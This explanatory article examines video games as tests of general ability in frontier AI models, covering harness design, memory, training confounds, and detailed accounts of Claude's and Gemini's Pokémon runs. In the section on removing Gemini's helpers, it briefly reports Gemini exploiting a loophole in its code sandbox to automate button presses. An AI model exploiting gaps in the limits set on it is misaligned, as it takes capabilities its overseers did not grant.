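# Unfamiliar Video Games as Tests of General Ability in Frontier AI Models

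## What a video game can test, and what can distort the result

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence for decades, from checkers and chess to Atari and StarCraft. Since 2025, AI companies, hobbyists and benchmark makers have also used games to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These are the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text, images and code, and people mostly use them for writing, programming and answering questions.

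The first public attempts were slow and relied on helper software, but progress since then has been quick. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone by July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 99.9% on non-public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. These results are hard to interpret because a model that finishes a game may have worked it out, but may also have absorbed a walkthrough in training, practised on near-copies, or had software do the difficult parts.

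### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs a program to connect it to the game. The program sends the model a screenshot or a written description of the screen, along with the available buttons. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with an action, such as "press A" or "walk left four squares". The program presses the buttons, waits for the game to react and sends the new screen. This loop repeats many thousands of times in a long game.

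Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes the loop in Anthropic's 2025 Pokémon stream, in which the model writes a paragraph about why to flee from a wild Zubat, presses a single button, and then looks at the game again. The model receives nothing between looks, so if its character walks into a tree, the collision shows up only in the next screen.

A step is one turn of the model. It can cover one button press or many, so step counts from different experiments are rarely comparable. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) froze each game once a second, asked the model for five short lists of actions to fill the next second, and then let the game continue. Two minutes of play took 120 requests. Without the freeze, a model that needs several seconds to answer would lose most action games before it had done anything.

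The program in the middle is called the harness. It shows the model the game and passes on its moves, and it may add memory, maps, tools or advice. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, writes its role as a formula:

$$(W_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) = H(W_t, c_t, a_t)$$

Here $W_t$ is the state of the workspace (in this case, the game), $c_t$ is the stored history, and $a_t$ is the model's action. The harness $H$ turns these into the next state, the next observation $o_{t+1}$, and an updated history. Everything the model sees or remembers passes through $H$, so how a game goes depends on the harness as well as the model.

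This matters most for memory. A model can take into account only the text and images that fit in its context window, and a long enough game overflows any window. The crudest remedy is rolling truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest part of the history. If the model learned on move 12 that the spikes are harmless while a bell rings, it loses that lesson when the harness deletes move 12. Compaction replaces the old history with a summary, which can include the fact about the bell. A separate setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns available on later ones. Without it, the model has a record of its moves and perhaps some brief notes, and must work out again what it was trying to do.

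These settings can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup with retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize found that the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes.

Summaries can also hurt performance. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a Pokémon harness by the independent developer Joel Zhang that summarised the history every 100 turns and condensed the summaries every 1,000. Once a false belief entered the summaries and the list of goals, the model could act on it for a very long time. A larger context window did not solve the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans when the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), though the report calls this observation anecdotal.

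Some harnesses also handle part of the visual perception. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known games. Its harness included a module that read the board from the game's own data and gave the model lines such as "Box at (2,3)", and a memory module that recorded recent moves and lessons. Without the harness, 60% of runs beat random play, excluding models that accept only text. With it, 86.7% did. The models are old now and the exact figures no longer matter much, but they show how much of a score can come from the software around a model.

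### What games demand together

Earlier game-playing systems, including DeepMind's 2015 Atari players and later systems for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, learned by reinforcement learning. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* explains that in this method a program plays one game over and over, sometimes millions of times, and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. Such a system could reach superhuman skill and then fail when the colours on the screen changed, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. Even AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go with a single method, needed hand-designed inputs and outputs, *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. A frontier model can, at least in principle, play a game without that practice, through the same text interface it uses for everything else.

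A person starting an unfamiliar adventure game might have to tell walls from doors, try objects to learn what they do, guess from a locked gate that the aim is to get through it, remember a key she saw earlier, and plan a route back that avoids the guards. This requires perception, exploration, inferring the goal, memory and planning within a few minutes, and a mistake in one spoils the others. Most exam-style benchmarks test these abilities separately, if at all.

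Ying and colleagues adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game required each of seven abilities. Water Sort requires planning, because a careless pour can ruin a position many moves later. Baba Is You requires learning hidden rules, because pushing blocks of text changes how the game works. The seven models they tested in early 2026 fell further behind people as games required more abilities at once. Newer models have since overtaken them, but the pattern supports the idea that games test how well abilities work together.

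Games are also practical to use as tests. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, thousands of them exist, and people can play the same game under similar limits, which provides a human baseline. Researchers proposed using games as a general test before any language model could attempt it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggested drawing games at random from a large space of possible games. In 2015, Lehman and Miikkulainen, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed that a program should have to play a diverse set of previously unannounced video games with only the information a human player gets. Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues have since proposed a more demanding test, in which a program must be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without prior training on them, in about the time a person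 would need.

### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

All these proposals require games the player has not prepared for. The best-known argument for this comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the maker of ARC-AGI-3. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The full definition, which ARC Prize quotes, measures this efficiency over a range of tasks and accounts for priors (what the system brings to the task), experience (how much practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the new situation differs from what it has met before).

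On this view, a high score alone is weak evidence of general ability, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. According to Popular Science, one curiosity-driven learning system may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while a typical human player figures out even new mechanics in under ten hours. The comparison is loose, because finishing a game is different from grasping its mechanics, but it is the kind Chollet has in mind.

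Under this definition, a system should cope with problems that are new to it and that its developers did not anticipate. A programmer who anticipates a problem can solve it in advance and supply the solution as training data or helper code, in which case the test measures the programmer's intelligence rather than the system's.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one sign of it. That weaker claim is enough for judging game results. A more practical problem is that nobody outside the company that built a frontier model can say what its priors are. Game tests usually count moves or playing time, and neither measures what the model absorbed before the game began.

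### Four ways to finish the same game

Suppose a model finishes Tidewell, an invented puzzle game set in a flooded tower. The player uses coloured bells to raise or lower the water until a boat floats level with the exit.

The model may never have encountered anything like Tidewell. It rings each bell once, observes that red raises the water two floors and blue lowers it one, and infers that red, red, blue will bring the boat to an exit on the third floor. This is transfer, which means success through abilities learned on other tasks. Even modest models can show it on a small scale. *lmgame-Bench* reports that further training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or on Tetris improved results on other games, on the planning task Blocksworld, and on the online shopping task WebShop.

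If Tidewell had come out in 2009 and a fan site listed the solution to every floor, a model could ring red, red, blue at once without testing a single bell. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, *lmgame-Bench* found that models whose output more closely resembled fan transcripts also scored better. The link disappeared after it masked names, reworded the text and made the models reason explicitly. Memorised knowledge can also mislead a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing an original Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for a TEA item that exists only in the remakes.

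A harness could also solve the game for the model. For example, it might read the water level from the game's memory and include a search program that returns the shortest sequence of bells, so that the model only has to make one request to the program. The model deserves much more of the credit if it writes that program itself during play. Such help can be very specific. In tests for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

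The remaining possibility is targeted training. Before the test, a developer could generate 100,000 puzzles about bells and water towers and reward the model for solving them. The model would then start Tidewell with a practised routine, even though the game was not among the puzzles, no walkthrough exists and the harness is bare. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how easily this could be done for any task with checkable answers. A model invents similar tasks and solves them, a program verifies the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning, then repeats the cycle. The paper distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which is preparation for the exact games in the test, from domain-specific overfitting, which is preparation for their general format. Outsiders can seldom rule out either because, as Ying and colleagues note, developers often do not disclose their training data.

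Changing the game helps to separate these explanations. If someone swaps the bells' colours, a memorised solution fails, while a model that experiments should recover. Removing the search program shows what the harness contributed. Practice on water towers would help little in a new game about railway signals. In real runs, more than one explanation usually applies, and the boundary between transfer and targeted training depends partly on how much the new task differs from the practised one. If training on Sokoban improves a model's play in another box puzzle, that is weak evidence of general ability, but an improvement in online shopping would be rather better evidence.

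### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

Experimenters call very different games "unfamiliar", and the word can hide which explanations remain open.

A model may know a lot about a famous game before it first plays it. According to Engadget, Claude could name Pokémon Red's gym leaders in order before it had played, though Anthropic had not trained it to play the game. Such a game still tests perception, memory and persistence, because a model that knows which opponents to beat must still find its way out of a forest. But it is a poor test of discovering rules, because the model may already know them. *OmniGameArena* (2026) showed a model screenshots from existing game benchmarks and found that it recognised a large share of the games and could describe how they worked.

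A game can also belong to a familiar type but have new or random content. When a card game deals a fresh set of cards and enemies every day, no walkthrough can list the right moves. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge of this kind in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Years of published strategy advice for the original Slay the Spire may still have helped the model. Success in this kind of game shows that a model can apply known principles to new positions, but not that it can discover those principles itself.

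Testing that further ability requires a game whose rules nobody has published, so that the model cannot rely on a walkthrough. The ARC-AGI-3 games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. The harness can still help the model. Developers can also still train it for this kind of game, because keeping particular games secret does not hide their format. The foundation has released 25 public games that show the grid, the colours and the controls, and a developer could use them to generate thousands of similar games. To counter this, the foundation deliberately designed the private games to have little overlap with the public ones in how they work.

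## Claude and Pokémon Red, 2025 to 2026

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy role-playing game with many walkthroughs online. Anthropic's Claude models knew much of that material but still needed more than a year of public attempts to finish the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began playing in February 2025 on the Twitch stream Claude Plays Pokémon, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed the game in May 2026. The stream was not a controlled experiment, but viewers could read the model's reasoning next to every move, so they could often tell why it had failed as well as where.

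The player walks through towns, forests and caves, catching creatures and using them to fight turn-based battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, then goes through a cave called Victory Road and fights a series of battles against the Elite Four and the champion. Some obstacles can only be passed with a special move, which the player must first find and teach to a creature. Cut removes certain small trees, Surf lets the player cross water, and Strength pushes boulders.

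### What the project was for

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee who helps the company's customers build AI agents, started the project on the side in June 2024. He told Engadget that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. He kept the helper software fairly simple because programming a route through the game would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did well. His colleague Dianne Na Penn gave The Information a related reason: multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal through many actions.

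In an early attempt, Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* reports that in June 2024 Claude kept trying to run from battles it could not escape, got stuck in a corner, and wrote a formal letter requesting a reset. By October it had beaten its rival and left the first town. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later won three badges, which Anthropic attributed to its willingness to try several strategies and question its earlier assumptions. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that Anthropic also described the run as a glimpse of "generalized reasoning".

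Hershey was more careful. In the week the stream began, he told The Information that 3.7 Sonnet would probably not finish the game, and that a model that finished it would make him "question some things" about how near artificial general intelligence was. By April 2025 he was less sure that finishing would mean much. He told Engadget that a very small set of new skills might be enough for Claude to finish, and that the benchmark would then stop being interesting.

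### The harness and its changes

In the original harness, Claude received a screenshot after each action and text that the software read from the game's memory. The text listed the character's location and coordinates, the badges and items, and the health and moves of each Pokémon. An overlay on the screenshot showed which squares the character could walk on. Claude could press buttons, edit its notes, or pick a visible square and have a navigation tool move the character there. The tool could not reach anything off the screen, so Claude had to decide which way to go.

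The notes were necessary because the game soon overflowed Claude's 200,000-token context window. To keep play going, the harness used compaction, which left the notes intact. A second model call, known to viewers as "Critique Claude", then checked the notes for errors and gaps. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), a post by a regular observer of the stream, reports that after the second public run Claude also got separate short-term and long-term text files that it could edit and archive.

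The models relied heavily on the overlay. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous hobbyist, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on a basic version of Hershey's software. In the opening bedroom, the models usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, identified it as the staircase, and then took 50 to 70 actions to stumble on the real stairs. This happened even though the overlay marked blocked ground with red squares and open ground with cyan ones. Without those colours, the models could not tell where they could walk. They also needed the written location label. Without it, they made up a location and acted on it.

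Hershey kept changing the harness, sometimes giving the model more help and sometimes less. For Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the navigation tool gained support for Surf and began to avoid floor tiles that spin or teleport the character, according to a changelog quoted by Levine, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. The harness also waited for a spinning character to stop before taking the next screenshot. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* (2025), a later report by observers of the stream, these changes made one maze of spinning tiles easier but not trivial, and Hershey also removed a number of tailored prompts.

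By Opus 4.7, the critic was gone, along with hints about reading the graphics, much of the general advice, and earlier limits on notes and button presses. Claude had gained a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots as a visual reference. It could also press more buttons in one step, including repeated presses of A to get through menus and dialogue.

### From Mt. Moon to the champion

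| Model | Furthest point | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | Mt. Moon, for nearly 80 hours in one run |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No real advance on 3.7 Sonnet | Erika's Gym and the Team Rocket Hideout |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | Cinnabar Mansion, for about 112,000 steps |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | Boulder puzzles in Victory Road, for months |
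| Opus 4.7 | End of the game | The same boulder puzzles, one of them for nearly a day |

Landymore reports in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wandered around Mt. Moon, an early cave with a few levels, for nearly 80 hours before it found the right ladder. The model walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and inched along solid walls looking for exits. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimates that 10,000 actions took about 40 hours, or roughly 140 hours for a three-badge run of 35,000 actions. It compares this with the 26 hours a person takes to finish the whole game.

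That human figure is unreliable because it comes from a website where players report their own completion times, and such players tend to be keen. In the discussion below the post, one commenter remembered being unable to leave the game's first room at age eight or nine, because the exit works only if the player stands on a carpet and presses down. So people also get stuck on trivial obstacles, though probably not for 80 hours.

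By April 2025 the run had reached about 215,000 actions, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. Claude was no longer making progress because it kept entering Mt. Moon, getting lost, using the move Dig to escape to the entrance, and starting over. *Research Notes* counts more than 100 such loops. The next four Claude models reached the usual sticking points sooner but got no further in the story.

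Opus 4.5 got further. It recognised doors and important buildings as soon as they appeared, and it could repeat a route if it had written the route down. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, it then spent about 8,000 steps, or four days, circling the gym of the fourth leader, Erika. A tree blocks the way in, and the move Cut can remove it. The model identified Cut as part of the solution, but tried to use it on the roof. Eventually it left to complete the Team Rocket Hideout, came back more than 13,000 steps later, and found the tree almost at once.

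Opus 4.5's next major stall was in Silph Co., an office tower where the player needs a Card Key that lies on the floor. The model had been treating items on the ground as worthless. It walked past the key several times, often misidentifying it as an irrelevant character, before picking it up for no apparent reason. It took just over 50,000 steps to get through the tower, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point.

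The Safari Zone, by contrast, took only about 8,000 steps. Hershey had identified it in 2025 as a likely barrier because the player must cross it within a fixed number of moves. Opus 4.5 kept good notes there and searched the area systematically. It left behind an item it needed to get Strength, but later identified the mistake and followed its notes back.

None of this helped much in the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 could not work out which switch affected which barrier, and it recorded its wrong guesses. It needed about 112,000 steps to find the key. It was stuck again in Victory Road, the last cave, when Opus 4.6 replaced it around step 230,000.

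Opus 4.6 started from the beginning and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Then it stayed there for months.

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue with much more help from its harness. Opus 4.7 was not better at everything. When it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to get a move that lights up the screen, although the overlay already showed where it could walk. It also moved back and forth between dungeons that it could have solved one at a time. But it had learned to walk around trainers instead of into their line of sight, which earlier Claude models never did. It lost a close battle against the champion, bought healing items and revives, and won on a later attempt.

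### The boulder switches: sight, memory or strategy?

In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open barriers elsewhere. Each switch is a single tile with a circle on it. The player must notice the tile, guess what it does, and plan a series of pushes, since boulders can't be pulled back.

According to one long-time observer, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 struggled with the boulder puzzles because they could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had far more possible positions, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7 saw the switches without the zoom tool, which Hershey had probably added to help the model see them. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. The higher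 limit may not have mattered much here, because a Game Boy screen has only 160 by 144 pixels, but the model was clearly better at making out small details.

Another viewer remembered the runs differently, saying that Opus 4.6, and probably Opus 4.5, did notice that the tile looked unusual but took it for an item or a floor decoration and moved on. Sometimes the model correctly proposed finding the target before moving the boulder, but then a ladder or an open path distracted it and it went back to pushing at random. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the following puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying up its files.

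If this recollection is accurate, an inability to see the tile cannot be the whole explanation, because a written description would not help a model that could not see it. Earlier in the game, too, what Opus 4.5 noticed in an image evidently depended on what it was looking for. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reports that it walked past the tree outside Erika's Gym while looking for an open path, then spotted the tree minutes later on its way back. In the Team Rocket Hideout, it spent about 9,000 steps around a spot where the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to its left, but it believed its goal was to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits, although it recognised the same kind of tile elsewhere.

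Opus 4.7's success does not settle the matter, because several things changed at once. The model had better vision, but it also had stored screenshots and gave up on failing tactics sooner. It was also lucky that it couldn't use Dig, a move earlier models had often used to leave a cave when they got confused, which reset the puzzles inside. Opus 4.7 had no Pokémon that could learn Dig, and it threw away the item that teaches the move. Another viewer thought Dig would only have slowed it down, since its notes were good enough to solve the puzzles again.

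Seeing the switch was not enough either. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had the switch's position in both its notes and its screenshots, but still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder to the left. The most likely explanation is that poor vision made the tile easy to dismiss, and poor strategy and memory meant that the earlier models rarely went back to check. One could test this by giving Opus 4.6 a permanent note describing the switch and changing nothing else, but nobody seems to have tried.

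### How false notes kept a model stuck

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* compares Claude to a person who cannot form new memories and relies on written notes. After each compaction, Claude's only record of earlier play was its notes and the latest summary. A guess looked the same in the notes as an observation, and it reappeared in every later prompt, long after the screenshot that could have corrected it was gone.

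The first public run ended when Hershey's team reset the game. By then, Claude's notes had filled with false statements about its progress and what it should do next, and it had become fixated on the southern wall of Cerulean City.

In the third run, Claude knew that it had to follow Route 4 to reach Cerulean City. Route 4 lies on both sides of Mt. Moon, and Claude concluded that it could reach the city from the near side without crossing the cave. Whenever it wandered into Mt. Moon, it treated this as a mistake. It deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, because the game then returns the player to an earlier Pokémon Center, and resumed its search for a path that does not exist. Engadget described this as one of Claude's more novel solutions. The tactic was inventive, but it took Claude away from the cave it needed to cross, sometimes when it was making good progress towards the exit. After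 one such return, Claude also deleted its notes on the cave because it believed it had already got through.

Contradictory evidence did not always correct the models' mistakes. *Research Notes* describes models that dismissed the location label as a game error until they were sternly instructed to trust it. They also gave text in their context more weight than their own knowledge. That knowledge included the fact that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of town, yet all three models would mistake an assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spend hundreds of actions trying to make the scene work. The weakness was not limited to Claude. OpenAI's o3 misjudged the position of three Poké Balls by a couple of squares and held on to the mistake for hundreds of actions, even though the correct position was visible on the screen.

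False notes also affected where Claude went next. Viewers noticed that it preferred to visit places its notes mentioned often rather than explore. Each useless visit added more notes about the same place. Even after correctly noting that it had thoroughly checked a wall and found no opening, Claude would check the wall again the next time it saw it. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* suggested that some equivalent of boredom might help, since a bored person would walk as far as possible in every direction and try everything.

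One remedy was the critic, which got Claude out of the Route 4 loop after 69 hours around Mt. Moon by pointing out that the model was repeating itself. But a critic that reads the same conversation as Claude can pick up the same false belief. *Research Notes* reports that this happened occasionally, although the critic helped more than it hurt. Later models needed the critic less. Opus 4.5 was quicker to notice that it was repeating itself, and Opus 4.7 finished the game without a critic.

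When an essayist asked Opus 4.7 for its favourite moments of Claude getting stuck, the model pointed to the same pattern, in which Claude wrote down a false belief and then treated it as true. The essayist compared this to children who get stuck in games because they hold on to a wrong assumption or think of only two or three things to try, and drew some advice for people from the comparison. One reader was sceptical, arguing that most small children are better at this kind of problem than Claude was, so the first thing Claude needed to learn may be something that nearly everyone can already do.

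### Why the step counts are hard to compare

Opus 4.5 took about 230,000 steps to reach Victory Road and Opus 4.6 took about 30,000, a difference too large to be an artifact of how steps were counted. Comparisons with Opus 4.7 are much less reliable, because that model could put longer sequences of button presses into a single step. For example, a model that took 20,000 steps with five presses each would use a third fewer steps than one that took 30,000 steps with two presses each, but it would press 100,000 buttons instead of 60,000. One viewer guessed that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

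Even that would not show that the older model was more efficient. Hershey presumably allowed longer sequences because the newer model could handle them, and an older model might have used them to make mistakes faster. A smooth line of progress on a chart of steps against milestones also hides a lot of going back and forth, because the game lets players do many tasks in different orders, and Opus 4.7 often left one dungeon half finished to work on another.

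Nobody reran the older models in the newer harness, mainly because of the time and cost. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.5 took more than 300 hours over its first 48,854 steps. At that pace, 230,000 steps would take about two months of continuous play, for a single run whose result might depend on luck. It is therefore unknown how much of Opus 4.7's success came from the model and how much from the new tools. The observers who followed the runs most closely credited the model with most of it. They thought it was only modestly better than its predecessors but had improved in the one respect that still mattered. Hershey had predicted something close to this in 2025.

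### Walkthrough knowledge and the question of training

Claude knew the names of the gym leaders and much else about the game. Across the runs, the models referred to the general plot, the approximate locations of dungeon exits, and the places where the player finds moves such as Surf. Later versions recalled that a tree on the east side of Cerulean City blocks the way out, and that an important key is on the fifth floor of Silph Co. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* documents similar recall throughout Claude Fable 5's reasoning in a later game.

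Such knowledge covered where to go, and working that out is a large part of the difficulty for a new player. It was much less useful inside puzzles, because it seems to have included almost nothing about how to solve individual ones. It could also mislead the models. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. But in the coloured version of Red that the models played, the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City has a blue roof, and every model at first mistook it for the shop. Opus 4.7 corrected itself by looking at a stored screenshot.

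Claude could know the walkthroughs without having been trained on the game itself, and observers disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained it that way. When Opus 4.5 picked out Erika's tiny figure in her gym, one commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* took it as a sign that newer models had seen more Pokémon images, since a newcomer to the series would not recognise her. Someone replied that all the models knew from text who the fourth gym leader was, and that earlier ones had failed because they could not make out things they knew about. Extra Pokémon images might have come in with general image training, but the replier doubted that Anthropic was training for the game, because the company had kept its harness limited even after Google and OpenAI overtook it.

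When Opus 4.7 won, the question of whether Anthropic had trained for Pokémon came up again. One reader thought that doing so would have made sense after so much publicity, since companies train for other benchmarks. Another replied that Anthropic would have done it earlier, and that the improvement was incremental, like earlier ones.

These replies make heavy training on Pokémon Red unlikely, since a company that wanted quick success would hardly have let four models in a row stall at the same places. They are weaker evidence against light training, which could also produce gradual improvement. The simple harness is little evidence of what the training data contained, and nobody in either exchange had access to that data.

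## Gemini and GPT in Pokémon: much help, then less

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude finished Pokémon Red, which is almost the same game. Gemini had much more help than Claude. Joel Zhang, who ran the project on the Twitch stream Gemini Plays Pokémon, built the harness while Gemini was playing. He removed large parts of it for later games, and Gemini still finished them. OpenAI's models were completing Pokémon games on a different harness, so there was no good way to compare the several impressive finishing times recorded by the end of 2025.

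### Two runs of Pokémon Blue

Gemini's winning run, which ended on 2 May, took 813 hours according to *Gemini 2.5*, and Zhang changed the harness along the way as difficulties arose. On 22 May he started a new game and kept the harness fixed. That run took 406.5 hours, so it must have ended in June. Accounts of the May win often give its time as 406 hours, which is the later run's figure.

The finished harness may not account for the whole improvement, because Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to act as someone completely new to the game, which Google thinks may have reduced its false beliefs. The size of the improvement also depends on whether it is measured in actions or hours. Observers counted about 106,500 actions in the earlier run and 36,801 in the later one, a drop of almost two-thirds. The hours only halved, because the average action took about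 40 seconds in the later run, up from about 28.

In his description of the project, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), Zhang says he intervened in the earlier run to improve Gemini's general reasoning, not to give directions for particular areas. He made one exception because of a bug in the game, telling Gemini to talk to a certain opponent twice to get a key. The later run had no hints. He planned to step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would improve the harness and start over.

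### What the harness did for Gemini

The harness helped Gemini most with seeing. It read the game's memory and gave Gemini a text description of the character's position, the map and the properties of each tile, including whether the character could walk on it. Gemini needed this because it could make little use of the raw pixels. At one point Zhang removed the images, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model played roughly as well without them. The Blue runs are therefore very weak evidence about visual perception.

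The harness also kept a map, which filled in as Gemini explored and stayed in its context as text. Claude had only its notes for anything off the screen. Zhang argued that the map was fair because people build mental maps as they play and language models could not yet do so. Supplying a map is a reasonable way to test a model's other abilities, but remembering the layout is much of what makes a cave difficult, as Claude's many hours in Mt. Moon showed. *Research Notes* describes a weaker aid, a tool that let models attach permanent labels to map coordinates, for example to record where a door led. It helped immediately, but only marginally.

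For difficult routes, Gemini could call Pathfinder, another copy of Gemini prompted to find routes. Pathfinder searched in its own reasoning, where it might simulate breadth-first search, which marks every square the character can reach in one move, then in two, and so on until it reaches the target. It found routes of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150. A similar helper, the Boulder Puzzle Strategist, worked out sequences of pushes for the puzzles in Victory Road.

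Both helpers were Gemini, so Gemini itself had the ability to solve these problems. Gemini Plays Pokemon notes that the model could occasionally solve the boulder puzzles without the helper. Zhang contributed by recognizing that these were separate problems, choosing a suitable method for each, and writing a prompt that let the model concentrate on one of them. The text data probably also meant that Gemini didn't have to spot the faint floor switches that held up Claude Opus 4.6 for months.

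A third copy, Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. Its suggestions came from Gemini's training, not from an outside guide, and were often wrong. Still, it did some of the work of noticing when the main model was stuck. Zhang's prompts also contained practical advice, such as a reminder to use Surf when a long route crosses water.

The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* described the play as largely autonomous. This was true in the sense that Gemini chose its own moves and goals, fought the battles and kept pursuing distant objectives for hundreds of hours. But a person had already decided how to divide up the hardest parts of the work. Zhang himself asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

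### Taking the helpers away

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, Zhang then replaced the prepared helpers with general tools. These let Gemini run code, edit a notepad and define its own helpers. Gemini beat the Elite Four on hard mode in August 2025 and completed Pokémon Crystal in November.

Gemini used the general tools to build much of what Zhang had removed. It found a loophole in the code sandbox that let it press buttons automatically, and turned this into a general tool for entering long sequences of button presses. In Crystal, it wrote a table in its notepad showing how the positions of the linked switches in the Goldenrod Underground affected the doors. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed to keep a similarly reliable record in the Cinnabar Mansion.

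Gemini also kept revising its tools. During the Elite Four battles in Yellow Legacy, it repeatedly rewrote the prompt for its battle helper, which grew, shrank and eventually became a main helper that used several smaller checks. Most of the changes went into a few navigation and battle tools, which never reached a final version. Frequent rewriting doesn't by itself show that the tools improved, but Gemini did finish the game with them.

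In early 2026 Gemini completed Pokémon Blue again, this time without the map, the prepared route and boulder helpers, or the ready-made data on walkable tiles. Observers considered this reduced harness comparable to Claude's. There is little public record of the run beyond notes on the Twitch stream. The run also took place after Google had released newer models, so it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have won without the help in 2025.

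### Does a tool the model writes count as help?

In the 2026 Blue run, Gemini could still write Python scripts to find its way. Scripts would spoil a test of whether a model can trace a long route without tools, but banning them from a test of general ability would be odd, because writing a useful script is part of that ability.

The model has to notice that its navigation is failing, think of a suitable algorithm, turn what it sees into a grid, and check whether the resulting route works. The grid has to be accurate, because a script that starts from a wrong map will find a wrong route. Zhang's Pathfinder had supplied the algorithm, and the tile data had supplied the grid.

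One reasonable objection is that the harness still has to provide somewhere to run the code, which makes the run harder to compare with Claude's. Another is that breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm, so writing it is more recall than invention. But choosing a known method and applying it in a new setting is a large part of what people mean by general ability.

An experiment in *Continual Harness* began with a minimal harness that gave the model screenshots, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a generic prompt. A second version started the same way, but at regular intervals a copy of the model reviewed recent play for failures such as walking in loops, then rewrote the prompt, helpers, scripts and stored notes without resetting the game.

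In Pokémon Emerald, the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 98% of the milestones with the minimal harness at a median cost of $215. When it built its own harness from scratch, it reached 100% for $130. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse with a harness it built itself, falling from 20% to at most 13%. Self-written tools helped only the model that was good at making and using them, which suggests that most of the credit belongs to the model. Some still belongs to the researchers, who had the model regularly stop to review its mistakes and told it what kinds to look for.

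### Why 6,470 steps and 173 hours cannot be ranked

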